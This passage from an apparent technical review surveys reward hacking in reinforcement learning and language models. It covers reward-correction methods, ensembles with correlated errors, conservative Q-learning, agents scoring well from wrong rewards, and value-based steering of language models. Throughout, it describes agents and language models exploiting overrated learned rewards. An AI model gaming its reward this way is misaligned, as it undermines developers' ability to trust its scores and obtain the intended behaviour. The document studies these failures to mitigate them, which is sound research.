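*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how to learn a correction to the written reward from comparisons instead of marks. Judges compare runs by the trained agent with runs by a reference policy, which may be a simple rule or an older system. Suppose the written reward ranks parking in the loading bay above driving the slow loop, but the judge prefers the loop. Either raising the reward for the loop or lowering the reward for parking could fit that comparison. The loss function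 favours lowering the reward for parking, since most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. Where the written reward already matches the judge's preference, the loss function keeps the correction near zero.

On reward-hacking tasks from Pan and colleagues, this method matched or beat all the alternatives, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A program following the Bradley-Terry model made the comparisons, and human judges might provide less reliable corrections. The reference policy can perform poorly, but it must avoid the exploit. If that policy also parked in the loading bay, the comparisons would not expose the error.

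### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that start from different random weights or train on different samples of the comparisons. The models tend to agree where comparisons are plentiful but can disagree where they are scarce, so disagreement is a warning that the learned reward may be wrong.

An agent can use this warning by training on the models' average score minus the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose three models score a step in the loading bay at 2, 1 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 1, so the agent receives 0 and prefers the slow loop, which earns 0.6. If all three models score the step at 1, the standard deviation is 0, so the agent receives 1 and parks the cart in the bay.

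Reward models trained on the same data are likely to agree on a wrong answer because gaps in the data and mistakes by its judges affect all of them, and because they usually share an architecture. If a stationary cart never caused damage in any clip, every model may give standing still a high reward.

To see how much this matters, let each model's error have standard deviation $s$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two models' errors on the same action. The average of $M$ models then has an error variance of

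$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. In the earlier example with 18 equally good actions, a single reward model made the chosen action look $1.82s$ better than it was. The table lists this overestimate for an ensemble's average.

| Correlation between the models' errors | 1 model | 5 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
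| 0 | $1.82s$ | $0.81s$ | 0 |
| 0.5 | $1.82s$ | $1.41s$ | $1.29s$ |
| 0.9 | $1.82s$ | $1.75s$ | $1.73s$ |

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble measures only the error they do not share. If each model's error has standard deviation $s$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the unshared part has standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, this is $0.32s$, so the ensemble looks about three times as accurate as it is.

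*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws a similar distinction for systems that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest average score. Errors on which the evaluators disagree cancel in the average, but shared errors that vary between responses can still be exploited. A shared error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally does no harm because it doesn't change which one is kept. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models share a bias, the policy trained on their average converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

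The clearest experimental evidence also comes from language models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking compared with single reward models. Ensembles worked better when their models had differed since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the later fine-tuning on preferences. Several kinds of reward hacking still persisted because all the models made similar errors.

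Disagreement between reward models can also be used to choose which clips to show a judge. Ibarz and colleagues tried this and found it no better than choosing clips at random, while the extra models slowed down the reward updates. Reward models may well disagree most about situations that a good policy never enters, and labels for those situations do little to improve the agent.

### Pessimism in learning from fixed data

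An agent that can act will try an action it overrates, and the observed result then corrects the Q-value if the reward is right. An agent that learns from fixed recordings can't try the action, so if the Q-network overrates one that is missing from the data, the Bellman target passes the error back to earlier states and nothing corrects it.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

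$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{D}}\, Q(s,a)\Bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the recorded data, $y$ is the Bellman target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest Q-value in the state, and the second is the average Q-value of the recorded actions. Suppose the Q-network values a left turn at 5 and a right turn at 9, but the data contains only left turns. The first term is 9.02, so the difference is 4.02. Minimizing this difference lowers the right turn's value and raises the left turn's. The Bellman loss keeps the left turn's value near its target, but there is no data on the right turn, so its value keeps falling until it no longer dominates the first term.

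Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, a version of this method never overestimates the value of the policy it evaluates. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, and single Q-values may still be too high. In a table with exact targets, this version has the same effect as subtracting

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

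from the reward, where $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded agent took action $a$ in state $s$. A policy that copies the data pays nothing, and a policy that favours rare actions pays a lot. In experiments, conservative Q-learning often achieved returns two to five times as high as those of earlier offline methods.

The guarantee concerns value under the reward in the data, so it doesn't cover errors in a learned reward. Pessimism can still help with such errors by accident. Suppose that in the loading bay, the recorded carts parked on 10% of steps and otherwise drove on. Pessimism then penalizes a policy that always parks by $\alpha(1/0.1 - 1) = 9\alpha$ per step, which cuts its learned reward from 1 to $1 - 9\alpha$. If the recorded carts always followed the slow loop once they were in it, the loop has no penalty and becomes the better choice when $\alpha$ exceeds about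 0.044. But if the recorded carts had always parked in the bay, parking would have no penalty either, and the cart would exploit the error.

A rare action that really is excellent gets the same $9\alpha$ penalty. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) describes such excessive pessimism as a known weakness of conservative methods. Its method reduces the pessimism by using targets that draw on several recorded steps, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. The method consistently beat methods with one-step targets on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data.

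Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the learned reward itself. They train the policy to beat the recorded behaviour while an opponent chooses the reward that makes the policy look worst. The opponent receives a penalty for departing from the fitted reward on the recorded runs. Few of those runs visit the loading bay, so the opponent can cut the reward for parking there with little penalty, and the policy learns not to rely on it. Changing the reward for behaviour that is common in the recordings brings a larger penalty, so errors there mostly remain. The method performed about as well as the best existing ones. Its theoretical guarantee requires recordings that cover the runs of a good policy.

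### Good scores from wrong rewards

Pessimism can make agents perform well even when the reward is wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, replacing the true rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets for a hopping robot, agents trained on these wrong rewards did much better than the recorded behaviour, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward.

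The hopper can learn to stay upright even with the reward negated because each recording stops when it falls, so the data contains nothing about what follows. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to anything outside the data, and the agent can stay within the data only by remaining upright. If each upright step scores −1 under the negated reward, the discounted total is −100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Staying upright still has the higher estimated value if the algorithm assigns less than −100 to what follows a fall.

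Li and colleagues prove that an offline agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward under three main conditions:

- The data includes every state and action that the best policy visits.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to keep the agent within the data over the long run, and not only at the next step.
- Of the policies that stay within the data, those that do best under the wrong reward are also nearly best under the true one.

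The third condition holds if an optimal policy produced all the recordings, because the agent can then stay within the data only by behaving optimally. It can also hold for recordings of poor behaviour if the longer runs are better.

The effect disappeared when these conditions did not hold. Recordings of the half-cheetah, a running robot, all last 1,000 steps however well it runs, and wrong rewards mostly led to scores no better than copying the data. When the recordings came from many different policies, the hopper and a walking robot could stay within the data in several ways, not all of them good, and the true reward generally led to better results. Conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking robot, except when trained on expert recordings. Implicit Q-learning was more robust.

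A high score from an offline agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is good. The walking robot of Rajaram and colleagues may be an example, since it kept its score despite a much poorer learned reward. Li and colleagues propose training on three wrong rewards as a baseline. If the best possible score is 100 and an agent trained on the worst of them still scores 80, the reward can account for at most 20 points. They also warn that, because of bias in the data, even the correct reward may lead to the wrong behaviour.

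A deep Q-network that explores for itself has no such protection, because it can collect data on whatever its reward favours.

### A lower discount factor where values are uncertain

The loading bay is attractive because a small error per step adds up to 100 when the agent counts 100 steps' worth of future reward. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits this accumulation. It trains several reward models on the same comparisons and a Q-function for each, then uses a smaller discount factor, such as 0.7, for the transitions in each batch where the Q-functions differ most. Parking forever in the overrated bay then has a value of $1/(1-0.7) = 3.3$, far below the 60 from the slow loop.

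This works only if the Q-functions disagree about the bay, so like any ensemble, it misses errors that all the members share. It also assumes that future values are positive. If the learned reward for parking were −1 per step, the lower discount factor would raise the value of parking from −100 to −3.3 and make the uncertain state more attractive. Since comparisons may not determine the reward's zero point, the designer has to ensure that the learned rewards are not negative. Yang and colleagues define their rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

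OPRIDE also requests comparisons between the two clips for which the models' estimates of the difference in value vary most. It therefore ignores disagreements about the reward that hardly affect long-term value. With only 10 comparisons per task, agents trained by implicit Q-learning averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The best alternative averaged 57.0, and a method that chose comparisons by disagreement between reward models averaged 30.4.

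Most of the gain seems to come from the questions. The table averages the results of a separate test on seven tasks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline with neither change | 46 |
| Lower discounting, random questions | 58 |
| Lower discounting, questions chosen by disagreement | 57 |
| Lower discounting, questions chosen by disputed value | 83 |

Lower discounting added about 12 points, and the better questions added another 25. Choosing questions by plain disagreement was again no better than choosing them at random.

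Yang and colleagues' results vary a good deal with the choice of the lower discount factor, although the paper describes them as robust to this choice. In a bin-picking task, the score was 93 with a factor of 0.7, 72 with 0.5 and 71 with 0.95. A factor of 0.7 was best in all four tasks they tested, but a designer could learn this only by measuring the true reward.

They also ran the wrong-reward baseline on seven tasks. In one where the arm sweeps an object, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the best wrong reward scored 29.0, so the comparisons clearly mattered. In a pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1 and a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5. In a soccer task, OPRIDE scored 45.4 and the negated reward scored 44.0. A good result on either of the last two tasks is almost no evidence about the quality of the learned reward.

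### Measuring Q-value errors on real robots

In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the error in the Q-values directly, with and without a correction based on human preferences. The robot received a reward only for completing the task, and this reward was not learned, so the study concerns errors in the Q-function and not in a reward model.

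A person supervised the robot arm and took over when it went wrong. If the person rescued the attempt, the reward for success passed back to all the earlier actions, including the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. The Q-function, or critic, therefore overrated those mistakes.

When a person takes over from the robot, their action is presumably better than the one the robot would have taken. If the critic values the robot's action at 0.8 and the person's at 0.6, it ranks them in the wrong order, by a margin of 0.2. The method, PACT, subtracts up to this margin from the Bellman targets for the bad stretch of steps that led to the takeover, and subtracts the most near the end of that stretch. A second network, which supplies no reward, finds these stretches by estimating the robot's progress from camera images and the arm's position.

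The table shows how far the critic's values lay above or below the discounted reward that followed, averaged over the bad stretches.

| Task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Inserting a block | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Picking up a banana | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Moving an aubergine to a plate | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Moving a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 |

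The correction replaced overestimation with underestimation, moving the average error from +0.055 to −0.102. The error shrank in magnitude only in the block task. However, the reference values are probably too high, because they come from successful attempts in which a person rescued the robot. Without that help, the robot would have succeeded less often from the same states, so the corrected values may be more accurate than they appear in the table.

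PACT raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. These gains can't be attributed to the lower Q-values alone, because PACT also trains the policy directly to imitate the person's actions. After 30 minutes on the block task, success was 90% with both changes, 80% without the imitation and 60% without the Q-value correction.

### Which remedy suits which error?

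Fresh judgements and corrections to a written reward reduce errors in the reward. PACT and double Q-learning reduce errors in the Q-function, and reward relabelling removes outdated rewards from the replay buffer. Ensembles, pessimism and lower discounting don't correct the errors but steer the agent away from where they are likely to be large.

| Problem | Most suitable remedy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
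| The agent has found an overrated behaviour | Fresh comparisons of its current play | The harm doesn't show in a clip |
| A written reward leaves out a known cost | ITERS or a correction learned from comparisons | The penalty has the wrong strength, or the reference policy has the same fault |
| Too few comparisons, so reward models disagree | An ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | The models share the error |
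| Inflated Q-values for actions missing from fixed data | Conservative Q-learning | A good action is also rare in the data |
| Small, uncertain reward errors add up over many steps | Lower discounting, as in OPRIDE | The models agree, or future values are negative |
| Mistakes get credit for a later rescue | PACT's correction to the Bellman target | The second network marks the wrong steps |

The hardest case is when all the reward models agree on a wrong reward for behaviour that is common in the data. Disagreement between the models does not reveal the error, and pessimism does not penalise the behaviour, so correcting the reward takes new judgements from someone who can see what is wrong.

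## Are Q-functions trained on learned rewards in language models?

A few researchers train Q-functions on learned rewards in language models. Most language models instead learn from rewards through policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of the model's words. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that policy gradients without a learned value function had become the default, and that only a limited number of papers had tried value-based methods. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took a similar view and attributed the preference for policy gradients to the huge number of possible actions.

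Yang and colleagues give two further reasons. First, a developer can easily have a model answer the same prompt many times and compare each answer's score with the average to see whether it was better than expected. Second, a learned value function, which could supply the same comparison, is usually another full-sized language model, so it doubles the memory needed. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, also note that earlier methods relying on value functions often did worse on language tasks than plain supervised training. They blame the training signal, which is nearly identical for every part of an answer, even though some parts make progress and others are mistakes.

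Developers who do train a value function mostly subtract it from the reward as a baseline. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that errors in a baseline make policy-gradient updates noisier without biasing them. In Q-learning, errors in the Q-function can change which word the model ranks highest.

### Text generation as a Q-learning problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding the token to the text gives the next state. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward is usually 0 until the end, when a reward model scores the whole answer or a program checks it.

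Text generation differs from Atari in several ways. The transitions are known and deterministic, so computing the Bellman target doesn't require averaging over possible next states. The state contains the entire history, so a score that depends on the whole answer causes no difficulty. The text can only grow, so the agent can't return to an earlier state to collect the same reward again.

The discount factor is nearly always 1, which is safe because every answer has a maximum length. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would be multiplied by about 0.00004 at the first token. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount factor below 1 would also favour shorter answers.

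With a single undiscounted score at the end, reward errors don't add up over steps. If the reward model is never wrong by more than $e$, no policy's value changes by more than $e$, and the policy loss is at most $2e$, compared with the earlier bound of $200e$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. But $e$ now has to bound the error on every text the language model could write, including texts unlike any the judges saw.

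Language models choose each token from a vocabulary that Yang and colleagues put at typically 32,000 to 150,000 tokens, compared with at most 18 actions in Atari. The larger action set makes overestimation a greater danger. If the errors in the Q-values were independent and normally distributed, the highest Q-value among 100,000 equally good actions would be too high by about 4.4 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.82 for 18 actions.

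### How a penalty turns Q-values into probabilities

Developers usually start from a reference model that already writes fluent text, and they penalise the trained model for departing from it. In each state, the policy then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, and $Q$ includes the penalties on later tokens. To find the best policy, define

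$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \beta \log\bigl(\pi^*(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\bigr) + \beta \log Z(s)$. Substituting this for $Q$ turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is 0 only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

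The quantity $V(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$ is the best achievable value after the penalty. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, as Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, prove:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0, the last term approaches the highest Q-value, as in ordinary Q-learning. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the average Q-value under the reference model.

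Suppose an answer has one token left, either A or B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, but the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 1.5. An agent that picks the token with the highest learned reward always chooses B and gets a true reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.9\,e^{1} = 2.45$ for A and $0.1\,e^{1.5} = 0.45$ for B, so a model that samples in proportion to these weights chooses B about 15% of the time.

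| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of B with the learned reward | Average true reward with the learned reward | Average true reward with a correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain maximum) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited (reference model) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The penalty limits the damage, but even at $\beta = 1$, training on the faulty reward leaves the model slightly worse than the reference model. A strong penalty also reduces the benefit of a correct reward.

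In general, overrating a token by $\delta$ multiplies its odds against the alternative by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so the result depends on its starting odds. If the reference model had given B a probability of one in a million, the trained model would write it only about 0.015% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty is therefore most useful against high-scoring text that the reference model would rarely write. It does much less to prevent a fault that the reference model already shows often and the reward model scores highly.

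### Training the model itself

Since each Q-value equals $V(s)$ plus $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a language model can act as its own Q-network, and training the Q-values also changes the policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) used this method with learned rewards, training a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in dialogue. It compared the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method for this purpose.

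The two methods scored similarly on the learned rewards. GPT-4o mini, a separate language model, preferred the Q-learning model's answers at every penalty strength tested. This is weak evidence that the answers were better, since the comparison used only 32 prompts per task and the uncertainty was large. The researchers also proved that their updates match those of a modified version of PPO, so value-based and policy-based training may differ less in practice than their names suggest.

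Clavier and colleagues wanted to learn from stored answers as well, as a deep Q-network does. They list three obstacles to using the original algorithm:

- A target network would be another copy of a model with billions of parameters.
- The reference model's raw outputs are poor initial Q-values, so training would change the model even if every reward were 0.
- A one-step target passes the final score back by one token per update, so a 500-token answer needs 500 updates before the score reaches its first token.

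Their method, ShiQ, uses no target network. It corrects the starting values with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the best policy, the final score minus the penalties on the remaining tokens equals $V(s)$ for every possible ending. In the example with $\beta = 1$, token A gives $1 - \log(0.845/0.9) = 1.06$ and token B gives $1.5 - \log(0.155/0.1) = 1.06$. ShiQ trains the model to make this equality hold from every position in an answer, which passes the score back faster. Because the equality must hold for each ending separately, the answers can come from any source.

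Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ with learned rewards on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers and on a third, UltraFeedback. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, a model with 7 billion parameters reached about the same reward as CoPG, an earlier method that needs pairs of answers. These scores came from a reward model, so they show that ShiQ can optimise a learned reward, but not whether people would like the result. ShiQ did better than CoPG in a separate test where a program checked whether the model had used software tools correctly over several turns. The researchers acknowledge that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model and, beyond the penalty, has no protection against flaws in a learned reward.

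Much of the other recent work uses rule-based rewards. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a single squared error for each whole answer. Their best model solved 30.5% of the problems in a 2024 competition, compared with 28.9% for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. When trained with one answer per question, their method used a third less memory than PPO but scored slightly lower on that competition (24.1% against 25.4%).

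Their penalty is weak, with $\beta$ set to 0.002, so such results may not carry over to learned rewards. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{500}$, so the penalty hardly restrains it. That is reasonable when the checker is right. But if a reward model overrated a bad answer by 0.05, the same $\beta$ would multiply that answer's odds by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

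*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) extended this method to a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It solved 84% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, ten points more than a policy-gradient baseline. Li also relabelled failures in hindsight, so if the model was meant to reach 24 but got 20, the algorithm changed the target to 20. This raised success on the first attempt from 56% to 64%. Relabelling requires a rule for finding the question that a wrong answer would have solved, and a reward model for helpfulness doesn't provide one.

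*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) depends even more directly on a checkable reward. He, Ye and colleagues prove that if every answer is either right or wrong, a model can find a right one using the Q-values of a policy that picks tokens at random. A token's Q-value is the chance of reaching a right answer by choosing that token and then picking the rest at random, so it is above 0 whenever a right answer is still reachable. Their practical algorithm only approximates this method, but on three sets of competition problems it solved 8.2 percentage points more of the problems on the first attempt than the best alternative.

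The theorem does not hold for graded scores, even accurate ones. Suppose one token leads to two endings that score 0.9 and 0, and another leads to two that both score 0.6. Choosing between the endings at random gives an average score of 0.45 after the first token and 0.6 after the second, so the model picks the second token and misses the ending that scores 0.9.

### Steering a fixed model

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use a learned value function during generation. The current text and the added token determine the next state, so when only the final answer is rewarded, a token's Q-value is the value of the text with that token added. The value network scores the text after each likely next token, and the decoding program multiplies the model's probabilities by the exponential of those scores.

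Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a learned reward in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They trained a value network so that its average prediction over an answer matched the score from a Skywork reward model. A different Skywork model then graded the steered answers to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with steering at every token.

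| Method | Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| Reward model applied directly to unfinished text | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Learned value network | 16.25 | 5.53 |

Scoring unfinished text with a reward model made the ordinary answers much worse, probably because reward models learn from complete answers. The value network improved both scores. Hu and colleagues used a separate grader to reduce the risk of rewarding answers that exploit the reward model, but the grader and the reward model are both Skywork models and may share errors, as members of an ensemble often do.

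Hu and colleagues got the best balance of quality and computation by steering only 20% to 80% of tokens, at points where the language model was unsure what to write next. Too much steering sometimes made the answers worse.

Other results with learned rewards are less encouraging. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), steering with a value network lowered performance under a Skywork reward model and barely improved it under the UltraRM reward model. The value network had failed to predict how finished answers would score. Applying the reward model directly avoided this problem, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The better choice therefore seems to depend on how well the value network has learned.

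Even an accurate value network reproduces the reward model's mistakes. According to Yang and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues proved that optimising a faulty reward more strongly at generation time often improves true performance at first and then lowers it. Khalaf and colleagues also propose an algorithm for finding the point where performance starts to fall.
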